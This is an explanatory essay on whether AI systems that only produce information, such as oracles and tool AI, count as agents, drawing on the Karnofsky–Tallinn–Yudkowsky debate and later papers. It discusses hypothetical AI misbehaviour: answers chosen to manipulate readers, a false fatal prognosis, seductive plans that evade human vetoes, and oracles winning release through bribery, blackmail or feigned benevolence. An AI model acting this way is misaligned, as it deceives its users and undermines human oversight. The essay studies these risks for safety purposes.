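# Whether an AI system that only produces information is an agent

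## What it means for an AI system to produce only information

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce only information. They answer a question, rank job applicants, estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant or suggest a route, and a person then acts on the output or doesn't. Other AI systems change things directly, such as by steering cars, buying shares or deleting files. People who worry about what highly capable AI might do have argued since at least 2011 about how much this difference matters. If a system that only informs people cannot act, then restricting it to information is an easy safety measure, and responsibility for what follows stays with the people who use it. If informing people is itself a way of acting on the world, the restriction provides much less protection. Courts and regulators face a similar question when a bank clerk approves whatever a credit-scoring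 program recommends.

The standard example in the debate is Google Maps. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that the charity had overlooked software like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best-scoring one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, send the route to a friend, or ignore it. A year earlier, in a published exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky had said that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you manage to hook the car up to it.

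### The basic terms

An information-only system is an AI system, such as a weather app, that outputs only text, numbers, rankings or files, which people or other programs may use or ignore. An actuator is any means of changing the world without a further decision by a person, such as a motor, a payment or a command run on a computer. Actuators are more common than they seem, because people mainly notice software that gives them information. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a car, which applies its stability control without first showing the driver a suggestion.

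Whether a system has an actuator depends on what people connect to it. Tallinn gave Karnofsky an extreme example, in which a trivial "master" program is connected to a program that only answers questions. The master program keeps asking which data packets, sent over the internet, would most lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere, and it sends whatever comes back. The combination acts, even though the question-answering program is unchanged. "Information only" therefore describes a model together with its connections and the people around it, and cannot be determined from the model alone.

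An oracle is an AI system confined to answering questions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes a superintelligent system that has no ability to act in the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The second definition treats answering as a kind of acting, so the two disagree about whether an oracle acts at all.

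Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), tried to define the boundary with a rule that an outside inspector could check: the most capable systems may only put pixels on a screen. When a reader asked about a phone assistant that reports the weather and can also call an ambulance on request, Byrnes answered that the version that places calls is an agent. He added a note in 2022 that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but the example shows how small a change to a product can make it an agent.

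Tool AI is Karnofsky's term for a system that computes and displays options for a person to use or discard. He distinguished it from an oracle because writers usually imagined an oracle as a confined machine with aims of its own, and a tool in his sense has none. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent executes A. Karnofsky's example was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It spoke its answers on air, but its operators could as easily have had it display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

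Engineers use "agent" in a looser sense. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automating research in cosmology, models an agent as a combination of a language model, the context it receives, and the tools available to it. By this definition, a chatbot becomes an agent once somebody gives it a search engine. The dispute over information-only systems is about a stronger sense, in which an agent selects its outputs for their effects on the world. A salesperson who changes the pitch to suit each customer is an agent in this stronger sense and needs only a voice. A language model that calls a calculator and prints the sum meets the engineers' definition, but this doesn't imply that it chooses the sum for its effects.

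Agency may also come in degrees. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make it depend on a system's goal-directedness, its intelligence and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act causally on the world. Yet the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome and could move little but one eyelid, dictated a book by blinking at letters. He came about as close as a person can to producing only information, and few of his readers would deny that he acted. Bengio and colleagues grant that even an AI system shut inside an isolated computer keeps some affordances, because it can interact with its operators.

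The last basic term is "human in the loop", an arrangement in which a person must approve an output before it takes effect. For example, a pharmacist checks a dose that a computer has calculated before handing over the medicine. The pharmacist, who either approves or stops a proposal, has a narrower role than the driver with a map, who chooses among routes and drives.

### Having effects and choosing outputs for their effects

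Whether a system's outputs have effects is a separate question from whether anything selected the outputs for those effects, though much of this debate conflates the two. Three familiar cases show that the answers can differ.

A reading of 39.5 °C on a clinical thermometer can lead someone to take a child to hospital. The thermometer has this large effect without choosing the number to produce it, and it would show the same number if nobody were looking.

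A travel guide that praises a quiet cove may fill it with visitors by the next summer. If the author was describing what she found and liked, the crowd is a by-product, even if she foresaw it. But if the publisher owned the hotel above the beach and included the praise to fill its rooms, the same sentence was chosen for its effect, and a reader could not tell this from the text alone.

A lobbyist gives a minister a briefing in which every sentence is accurate, but she chose those facts over others because of how they would affect the minister's vote. Even if the minister never opens the briefing and it has no effect, the lobbyist still chose its facts to influence the vote.

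*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned this contrast into a test. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm, however, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

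In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Going right wins the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, and going left wins it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is moved so that q drops to 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learnt of the change goes left. An observer can tell from this switch, without looking inside the mouse, that its choice depended on what the choice would bring about.

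The thermometer fails the test because it would still show 39.5°C if hospitals began turning feverish children away. The lobbyist passes because she would write a different briefing if she learned that the minister cares more about jobs than safety.

Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, affects the world but doesn't choose its routes for the sake of those effects, which can be enormous. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), points out that countless drivers follow such routes and thereby change the traffic, sometimes for the worse through Braess's paradox. In a standard version of the paradox, 4,000 drivers cross a town by two roads. Each road has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on one road and last on the other. When the drivers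 split evenly, each needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a routing program finds a short cut, which takes no time to drive, from the end of one narrow stretch to the start of the other. The short cut is each driver's quickest option, so all 4,000 use it, and the trip grows to 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver could do better by being the only one to ignore the advice. The program gave every driver a correct answer, and no part of its calculation aimed at making their trips 15 minutes longer.

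The test can give different results for a system alone and for the system together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater has been rebuilt to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, when developers finish training an AI model and freeze its parameters, the training may have selected outputs for their effects even if the running program does not. Developers commonly tune chatbots on human ratings, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes as rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on the raters' preferences. The question of whether outputs were chosen for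 their effects must therefore specify when and by what process. For an ordinary chatbot, the answer may be that this happened during training but no longer does.

### A restriction that somebody chooses

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that every software application he knew of worked essentially as a tool. In early 2025 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, and as of late 2026 developers sell their leading models with tools that let them search the web, run code and operate a computer. A system that only produces information is now usually a more capable product with its tools switched off or not connected. Even so, a very large number of people use the same models only for answers and advice, such as what a rash might be, whether to take a job or how to word a difficult letter.

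The restriction is easy to lift. Bengio and colleagues note that a user could turn their proposed non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, doing it, and reporting back what happened. Keeping the restriction also slows decisions and takes up staff time. Gwern points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each high-frequency trading decision, speeding up the machine can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. Trading firms therefore have a lasting incentive to remove the human. Hospitals and ministries have less need for such speed, but they also pay for the hours their staff spend checking.

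### Three positions

Karnofsky holds that a system without actuators cannot act, because it only computes and displays results, and whoever uses them is the one who acts. Yudkowsky holds that text changes the world when people read it, so a system that selects an explanation to show its user has selected an action. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues hold that a system that influences the world is an agent only if it chooses its outputs for their effects. They propose a predictor that would forecast the consequences of its own answers but would not choose answers to bring about any of those consequences.

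For a pocket calculator the choice between these positions hardly matters. It matters in cases such as these:

- Several answers to a question are equally acceptable, and something has to settle which one the user sees.
- Advice varies in strength. People ignore some advisers and obey others almost without fail, and an adviser whom everyone obeys has much of the power of someone who gives orders.
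- A ranked feed of posts or videos only puts items in order, but the order shapes what people look at, and what they look at shapes the next ranking.
- A person can run a program or synthesise a molecule that an AI system has designed without understanding how it works.
- Human advisers with no formal authority have sometimes controlled the people who had it.
- An official may approve every recommendation that arrives, the wrong ones included, in which case it is unclear what the approval adds.
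- European data protection law, and laws modelled on it, set special rules for decisions made solely by automated means, so courts have to say when a score or a recommendation already amounts to the decision.

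## The case that a system without actuators cannot act

Karnofsky first defended this position in 2011, in emails to Tallinn about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at every kind of intellectual work. Tallinn thought that even an AGI that only answered questions could do enormous damage. Karnofsky wrote a few lines of code to show how he imagined such a machine, and asked Tallinn which part worried him.

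### A program that ends in a report

What Karnofsky and Tallinn published is pseudo-code, which programmers write for people to read and not for a computer to run. Suppose that a user asks for a quick way to the airport that avoids tolls. The lines then do the following:

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the request into a rule for scoring outcomes. An early arrival raises the score and a toll lowers it.
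2. `foreach action in all_possible_actions` starts a loop over a fixed list of options, in this case three routes.
3. `prediction_function(action, data)` estimates what would happen if the user took the route. It works from a fixed set of data and cannot go out and collect more.
4. `utility_function(action_outcome)` scores the prediction. Say that the motorway takes 30 minutes but charges a toll and scores 40, the ring road takes 38 minutes and scores 62, and the road through town takes 55 minutes and scores 45.
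5. `if (utility > leading_utility)` compares each score with the best one so far and keeps the higher. After three rounds the ring road is the leading action.
6. `report(leading_action)` shows the ring road to the user. Karnofsky imagined a display that would break the action into its parts and let the user see predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

A programmer would only need to replace `report` with `execute` in the last line to turn the program into an agent. Karnofsky argues that nothing before that line affects the world. The program might calculate that the best action is to rewrite itself or build another AGI, but it could only suggest doing so.

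He told Tallinn that the program would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and that he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the program itself. On this view, if a dictator asks the program for a weapon design and then builds the weapon, only the dictator has acted.

Tallinn answered that the prediction function worried him. A machine working on a very hard question might seize more computing power to solve it, and he wanted designers to explain what would prevent this. He and Karnofsky had agreed that the machine could do all intellectual work, so he thought that giving its hardest part a short name made the function "a rug" that could hide every problem. Karnofsky replied that anything that compares actions must be able to estimate an action's consequences without performing it, as people do when they think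 before they act. Tallinn was right that naming a function does not rule out side effects. But a program that can seize other computers has an actuator. His objection therefore casts doubt on whether engineers could build a powerful system without actuators, but does not settle whether such a system would act.

The code also requires that programmers be able to separate the step that scores the actions from the step that carries one out. Karnofsky stated this condition in his 2012 essay, in the part that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He suspected, without much confidence, that all intelligence has this form. Today's language models don't fit this form well, because they generate text piece by piece and contain no list of scored actions for a programmer to display.

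A defender can instead place the boundary between the model's text and the software that acts on it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents in which surrounding software converts a model's text into tool calls, queries or running code. A model that writes a command to delete a file deletes nothing until another program runs the command. With the boundary here, the model still has no actuators, but it also lacks the transparent display that Karnofsky was counting on. The reasons the model gives when a user asks for them may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

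### What the person is supposed to add

When a program only produces a report, a person has to carry out the plan. Defenders expect several benefits from this, each of which depends on an assumption about the person or the situation. Suppose software at a waterworks predicts that a main will burst and recommends closing a valve, which would leave a hospital without water for an hour. A duty engineer reads the recommendation.

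The engineer can refuse a recommendation, just as Karnofsky's user can discard a route. This veto protects the hospital only if she is more likely to refuse bad recommendations than good ones. If she refused one in ten at random, she would still have a veto, but she would block good and bad recommendations at the same rate.

She has time to inspect it. In *When the Machine Starts to Act*, the computer scientist M. T. Rashid calls this "the human interval between knowing and doing", in which people hesitate and may notice that a possible action is harmful, illegal or premature. The interval helps if the main holds while she thinks, the screen shows enough to reveal a mistake, and she knows enough to spot it.

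She can compare the recommendation with other sources, for instance by reading a pressure gauge or phoning a colleague near the pipe. This assumes the sources are independent. If the software based its prediction on the same faulty gauge, and the colleague is looking at the same software, their agreement is almost no evidence that the recommendation is right.

Mistakes are also easier to reverse when a person has to carry out the system's recommendations. If the system wrongly recommends closing a water valve, the water keeps flowing until the operator acts, and before then she has lost only the time she spent reading. She may also be able to close the valve partway and watch the pressure. This benefit assumes that the harm comes from the act and not from the message, and that the act can be stopped or undone. The first assumption fails if the screen falsely tells a crowded room that the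 water is poisonous, because switching off the screen won't make people forget the message.

Finally, somebody is responsible for closing the valve. The engineer's name is in the log, and an inquiry can ask her why she did it. It is fair to blame her only if she understood the choice and was free to choose differently. If her employer disciplines everyone who overrides the software, the employer has made most of the decision for her.

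Karnofsky suggested that programmers could gradually give a tool more autonomy in collecting data by removing particular steps of human review once experience had shown that the program's proposals were sound. On his account, then, the case for a review step depends on how well the program performs.

### Later versions of the argument

In his 2019 defence of oracles, Steve Byrnes assumed that researchers had solved the hardest problem and could build an oracle that always gave honest and non-manipulative answers. He asked whether society should stop there or go on to build agents. Gwern had argued that competition would push people towards agents. Byrnes replied that, however powerful a safe system becomes, somebody will be tempted to build a stronger and less safe one. He concluded that people will eventually have to agree on a stopping point, and that oracles are a good one because they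 could already speed up research and improve decisions. If an oracle proved too weak, its users could ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves.

Byrnes also argued that oracles leave a technological barrier. If a company runs an agent that asks for permission, a rogue employee only has to remove that step, whereas an employee who starts from an oracle has to build the rest of the agent. He thought this barrier was probably not very high, and Tallinn's "master" program, a simple loop that asks an oracle what to do and does it, supports his caution. Byrnes's case for a rule that auditors can check, under which the most capable systems may only put pixels on a screen, has held up better, because an inspector can find out what a system is connected to more easily than what it is trying to achieve. One reader objected that even pixels change the firing of neurons in whoever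 looks at them. Another expected companies to insist that each upgrade still complied with the rule. Byrnes conceded that his argument would be moot if no agreement on such a rule could ever hold.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler tries to show how advice could be excellent without being manipulative. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, in which agents are only one kind of product. He distinguishes a system that developers optimise for results from one they optimise for results *given* what the client does.

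Suppose that treatment A cures 80% of the patients who take it, treatment B cures 70%, and nobody recovers untreated. A is unpleasant, so only 50% of patients accept it when a doctor recommends it, while 90% accept B. Recommending A then cures 40% of patients (0.5 × 0.8), and recommending B cures 63% (0.9 × 0.7). A system that chooses its advice to cure the most patients will recommend B, or will play down A's side effects so that more patients accept it. A system that only predicts each treatment's effects will report the 80% and 70% cure rates and list the side effects, because it gains nothing by persuading patients.

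Karnofsky's code can be read in two ways. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether the prediction function calculates what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs it. Under Drexler's distinction, the defender should choose the first reading, but that doesn't guarantee that developers will. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". For example, a clinic that pays for software according to how many patients it cures would be buying software that predicts the effects of its own output.

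### When an output becomes an intervention

Rashid (2026), in *From Recommender to Actor*, looks for the point at which advice turns into action in current software. The paper starts from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, and follows what happens when developers also let the model call other programs. Its account of the threshold has four criteria, which Rashid's essay about the paper restates as questions:

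- Causal efficacy: can the system change something outside itself?
- Autonomy: does it choose the means, or does it only follow a precise instruction?
- Irreversibility: would the consequences be hard to undo?
- Moral salience: does the action matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust?

Rashid says that when the answers are yes, people have delegated "executable authority" to the system. An assistant that picks a supplier and pays a large, non-refundable deposit meets all four criteria. An assistant that tidies a folder of drafts and lets the user undo the changes meets the first two at most, but it has an actuator and has done something. The four criteria therefore identify the actions that most need governing rather than all actions.

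The dispute over information-only systems depends mostly on the first question, which is less clear than it looks. A printed warning that makes people leave a theatre has changed something outside the printer. For advice not to count as action, the question has to mean "can the system change something without a person deciding to?", and Karnofsky's position already assumed that reading. Rashid shows how a defender of this distinction would classify modern products but gives no independent reason to accept it.

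Rashid's remedies are easier to use. The first is for developers to record what the user asked, what the model retrieved, which tool it called and what changed. The second is to preserve ways to pause or roll back an action. The third is to require confirmation for some actions and refuse others outright. These measures are meant to restore some of the ability to inspect, reverse or veto actions that a human step was supposed to provide, in systems that no longer have that step.

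### Whether users will keep the boundary

Many readers of Karnofsky's essay doubted that people would leave the last line of the code unchanged. One wrote a parody in which the program receives the goal "peace on earth" and prompts its user to press Enter to achieve it, and two years later only crickets are left. Another reader pointed to autopilots, trading algorithms and pacemakers, where people had already handed decisions to machines that were faster or better at them.

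People often give AI systems the means to act simply because it saves effort. Rashid describes giving a coding assistant nearly full access to a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one, and watching it build a spreadsheet and an interactive website. Some months later, another assistant was repairing drivers, adjusting system settings and searching for cheap flights to Bangladesh. The assistants took over chores, and none of the tasks was alarming. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) reports a similar change in recommender systems, programs that suggest products or films. It proposes a spectrum of delegation, with a wide middle range where people and software share the decision.

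In 2011 Karnofsky wrote that people don't connect software to an acting agent until they are very confident that it is safe. His claim has held up better for cars, which companies tested for years before removing the driver, than for office software, where assistants that can edit files or send email are now ordinary products. Tallinn was sceptical from the start. In his summary, Karnofsky was nearly certain that the first AGI would be like Google Maps, would have no side effects and would never be used to create a different kind of AGI. Tallinn gave that combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%.

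Defenders can reply that all this concerns deployment, and that a system without actuators still doesn't act. If a man gives his financial adviser power of attorney, she can trade his shares from then on, but it doesn't follow that she was trading them when she only wrote him letters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) supports this separation between a system and its deployment. It distinguishes a model's competence from its integration with other software, and both from the authority that a deployment grants it. The same model can have anywhere from no authority to a great deal, depending on the deployment.

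The reply is sound, but it makes the position less useful as a promise of safety. The claim that a system cannot act holds only for its current setup, which a user could change in an afternoon, so anyone who relies on the claim has to keep checking the setup. Karnofsky accepted part of this when he wrote that security is the way to stop people who would launch a dangerous agent to gain power. Drexler argues that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. That is plausible for a merger, which takes months anyway, but less plausible for a thousand small approvals a day.

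Those approvals also show a gap in the reply. If a clerk clicks "accept" on everything, the software is still not connected to an actuator, and its last instruction is still `report`. By the defenders' test, the clerk performs all thousand acts, even though the outcome would be the same if the software executed them itself.

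## The case that every output is an action

Opponents of Karnofsky's position would say that the software acted before the clerk clicked "accept", because it put one recommendation on the screen when it could have put up another. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The system could produce many different outputs, and it produces one of them.
2. People who read different outputs go on to do different things.
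3. Selecting an output therefore amounts to selecting among possible futures.
4. A system that selects among possible futures acts.
5. A system that only produces text therefore acts whenever its text influences a reader. Text is its action space, meaning the set of moves open to it, just as the legal moves are a chess player's action space.

Few people would deny that a chatbot could have answered differently. Whether a different answer would have changed what its readers did varies from case to case, and a report that nobody opens changes nothing. Someone who considers the system a tool can accept all this and still deny that selecting among futures is enough for acting, because the person who reads the output makes the final choice. One answer is that people already say a general who orders an attack has acted, although soldiers do all the fighting. The comparison is weaker for a weather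 forecaster, because her listeners don't have to obey her.

People who study how to confine a powerful AI have taken the argument seriously, because answers are the only channel that confinement leaves open. *Thinking inside the box* finds that even an oracle "presents considerable challenges". *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes perfect confinement and points out that "the AI can affect the world through its answers". It lists bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence among the ways such an AI might get people to release it, but says it is unclear how easily answers could manipulate anyone.

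### The reader as part of the environment

The argument can be written as a decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. The model needs three ingredients:

- π(m | s) is the system's policy, the probability that it outputs message m in situation s. The situation includes the question that somebody has asked.
- ρ(a | s, m) is the probability that the reader does a after reading m.
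- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to situation s′ when the reader does a.

For Karnofsky the reader acts, so a is the action. His opponents move the reader into the environment by summing over everything the reader might do:

T(s′ | s, m) = Σₐ ρ(a | s, m) · P(s′ | s, a)

T gives the probability of each future given each message. It has the same form as P, with the message in place of the reader's act. If readers ignore the system, ρ is the same for every message, so T is also the same for every message and the system has no influence.

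Suppose that software in a town of 1,000 households forecasts a 10% chance that the river will flood tonight. It can display "Flooding is unlikely tonight" or "The chance of flooding tonight is one in ten". Both messages are true, and neither affects the river. Say that 5% of households leave after reading the first and 40% after reading the second. Compared with the first message, the second lowers the expected number of households caught in a flood from 95 (0.1 × 950) to 60 (0.1 × 600), but raises the expected number that leave unnecessarily from 45 to 360.

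The algebra shows that treating messages as actions is coherent, but not that it is the right way to describe the town, because a modeller can just as well leave the residents outside the environment and call them the ones who act. The formula also contains no goal, and it would hold even if the software picked its sentence at random.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows how rewarding a question-answering system for correct answers can give it an incentive to influence the world. In the paper's diagram of such a system, arrows show what influences what. One arrow runs from the system's answer to the state of the world, because people who know the answer take it into account when they trade. The system can therefore influence the world, and it has an incentive to do so because an answer that makes itself true earns the reward. For example,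 an announcement that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it. Some designs, such as the counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, remove either the ability or the incentive.

An adviser's choice of what to reveal, and to whom, can also matter. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two rivals each search one place. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure, worth 1. Otherwise each gets ½. Without advice, each player wins ½ on average. If an AI tells only one player where the treasure is, she always picks correctly and her rival does so half the time, so she wins ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾ on average. If it tells both, they search the same place and get ½ each, so the advice changes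 where they search but not their average winnings. In another of the paper's games, the AI can help one player by revealing part of what it knows but not by revealing everything.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI. It describes an oracle that interacts with a persistent world, such as a question-answering language model, as an agent "whose action space is text-output", with reduced control and "action-bandwidth". Bandwidth here means roughly how much an agent can do in a given time. A robot arm may adjust several joints many times a second, whereas a chatbot sends a few paragraphs and waits for somebody to act on them.

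The world has to be persistent so that today's answer can influence tomorrow's question. Genewein and colleagues argue that even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to manipulate its users into asking more predictable questions. Suppose that a system gets 99% of arithmetic questions right but only 60% of questions about quarrels at work. If users ask equal numbers of each, it is right 79.5% of the time. If its answers discourage people from asking about quarrels, so that nine questions in ten are arithmetic, its accuracy rises to 95.1%, although it is no better at either kind of question. The incentive disappears if the goal covers only the current question and the answer can't affect whether it turns out to be right.

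In the preceding paragraph, however, Genewein and colleagues say that high cognitive ability can in theory exist without agency, and they give oracles as the example. Both statements can be true only if "agent" has two meanings. A chatbot is an agent in the sense that its action space is text, but it may have no goals of its own.

### Choosing what to explain

Karnofsky's program ended with a one-line instruction to report the best action. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky argues that this line hides a hard problem. He lists four components whose workings the design doesn't specify, including the one that explains the chosen plan to the user.

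Explaining a plan looks easy with Google Maps because the program only has to draw a line on a map. Yudkowsky's contrasting example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Suppose it tells you to move a pawn or lose the game, and you ask why. The full answer is a tree of billions of sequences of moves, each ending in a position that the machine has scored. Nobody can read that, so the designers will want a shorter explanation. Many are possible, so the program needs a criterion for choosing among them. Yudkowsky writes that it has to model the user and the universe, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the universe, and "select from among possible explanation-actions on this basis". Besides ranking plans, the program now ranks possible explanations by how they would affect the user's beliefs.

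Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an example adapted from a reader, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient can't get rid of it and will inevitably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that a patient who reads this will commit suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost and with a 100% success rate. Suppose the alternatives are an operation that costs $20,000 and works 90% of the time, and tablets that cost $2,000 and work 70% of the time. If the program scores its answers only on cost and whether the disease is gone, it will rank the hopeless prognosis above both.

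A designer could add the patient's survival to the score, which would fix this case but not others like it. Checking the forecast against the outcome wouldn't help much either, because the patient does die soon. The false claim is that death was unavoidable, and nothing that later happens to this patient will reveal the error.

The example depends on the program predicting how the patient will react to a message and counting that reaction as one of the message's effects. If the program only estimated what each treatment does to people who undergo it, as Drexler would prefer, it would never consider the prognosis, because a prognosis is not a treatment.

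Yudkowsky considers three things a designer might tell the program to maximise when it chooses an explanation, and describes how each could go wrong. These failures are easier to compare in a single case, such as a smoker who asks about her cough.

- The accuracy of the user's beliefs sounds like the safest choice. But the program can make a belief accurate by changing the facts, as the hopeless prognosis did. If it tells the smoker that she will never manage to quit, she may stop trying, and the statement comes true.
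- If the program maximises the goodness of the outcome, it may output something false whenever the falsehood leads to what it defines as a good result. It might report a shadow on the smoker's lung that isn't there, because frightened smokers are more likely to quit.
- If it maximises the user's happiness, Yudkowsky expects pressure to persuade people to take drugs. A milder failure would be to tell the smoker that her cough is nothing to worry about.

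Yudkowsky doesn't say that any of these failures is certain. He offers to show a neutral judge how any sufficiently precise design would go wrong, but he doesn't prove that every such design would. He also admits that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Karnofsky could therefore accept that explanations are actions and still hold that the approval step makes a tool much safer than an agent.

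A defender of tools can also fix the format of explanations in advance, so that the system doesn't have to choose among them. A map program, for example, can always show every driver the distance, the time and the tolls. This works for routes because drivers know what they need to be told. It works less well for a plan with thousands of steps, because somebody or something has to decide what to leave out.

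### Plans that nobody can read

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, examined plans of that size in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagines people asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. On the optimistic picture, the tool lists two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. People pick the cure, whereas an agent would already have killed everyone. Armstrong expects a much longer list, with separate plans for killing everyone with plagues, nuclear weapons or nanobots, plans for lobotomies, and mixtures of all these. The acceptable plans might not be on the list. Even a plan with ten steps and 20 options at each step has about 10 trillion versions, and reading them all at one per second would take more than 300,000 years.

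Armstrong grants that a list of terrible plans is still useful, because programmers can see from it that they have described the goal badly and need to correct it. But this works only if people can tell what a plan would do. He expects an efficient plan to look like a set of routine tasks, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. People would have to rely on the tool's summary to learn what those tasks would achieve together.

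The designers then need a criterion for good summaries. Suppose they choose "humans in the future would agree that the summary was good". The top-ranked plan might be to kill everyone, with the summary "cure all humans", since nobody would be left to disagree. Another might alter people's minds until they agreed. Armstrong concludes that the criterion for summaries takes the place of the agent's rule for scoring outcomes, so a mistake in it does as much damage. Having people compare several summaries and choose the best doesn't solve the problem, because those people don't know the plans being summarized. The designers can train the tool on small problems that people can check, but good summaries of small problems don't guarantee good summaries of plans that affect the whole future.

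Armstrong also argues that requiring people to carry out a tool's plans changes which plans the tool ranks highest. An agent could begin a plan that starts by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and the tool would rank it low. It would instead give a high rank to plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Armstrong calls such plans seductive, and he judges a tool only slightly safer than an unrestricted agent.

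One commenter pointed out that predicting people's reactions can also make plans more reasonable. Operators would reject a plan to kill everyone, so a tool that predicted the rejection would have no reason to propose it. Such prediction helps only when operators can recognise a bad plan.

The discussion then turned to a more ordinary request, for advice on building a sturdy bridge. A tool could list the designs that would be sturdy if built, or it could choose its list so that its readers end up building a sturdy bridge. Suppose the strongest design is ugly and the town council would reject it. The first tool would put that design at the top of its list, but the second might leave it out or describe it flatteringly. The commenter concluded that a tool takes the consequences of proposing a plan into account when the plan's score depends on how the operators would respond to seeing it. Armstrong's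 argument about seductive plans therefore applies to only some tools, although all of them output only text.

### Thermometers, books and calculators

The obvious objection to the numbered argument is that it also applies to things that are not agents. A clinical thermometer shows one of many possible readings, and parents respond to it. By the argument's standard, the thermometer selects among futures and therefore acts. A printed book may not meet that standard, because its text is fixed. But an electronic edition that opens at the reader's last page does produce one of many possible outputs, and nobody thinks that this makes it an agent.

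Computer scientists often accept this consequence. Roli's slides, *Intelligent agents*, adapted from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. They describe an agent by a function f: P\* → A, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. I2AI's lecture notes, *Environments & Agents*, quote the textbook's remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =". The textbook adds that this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". If "agent" is this broad, it covers every information-only system, but it also covers doorbells, so the word no longer helps anyone decide which systems to worry about.

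Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) doesn't treat answering questions as proof of agency. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom counts calculators as narrow oracles, or question-answering systems, and allows that an oracle could be either a tool without agency or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

The same summary quotes an older argument by Yudkowsky that a superintelligent oracle, at least, could not be a tool without agency. He argues that the right answer is a tiny target among all possible responses, so the system needs goals to direct its thinking towards it. He suggests that people overlook this because telling somebody that it is 7:30 doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. In the next week's discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, a participant read Bostrom as saying that a strong enough search is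 more or less a goal. The discussion also contains a counterexample, a general-purpose constraint solver, which searches hard without anyone expecting an agent to emerge. Software that fits 500 exams into 40 time slots, for instance, has to find a very rare arrangement, but it searches only for a timetable without clashes, and what students do after reading it plays no part in the search.

A better reply to the charge of triviality is to add the premise that the system uses a model of the reader to select its output. In the notation above, the policy π has to depend on an estimate of ρ, the reader's response. The thermometer has no such estimate, and neither does the flood software if it always prints the forecast in the same format. The software does meet the condition if it estimates how many households would leave after reading each sentence and chooses the wording accordingly. Suppose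 residents grow tired of warnings, and only 10% now leave after reading "one in ten". The fixed-format software would print the same sentence as before, but the software that estimates responses might switch to "Leave now".

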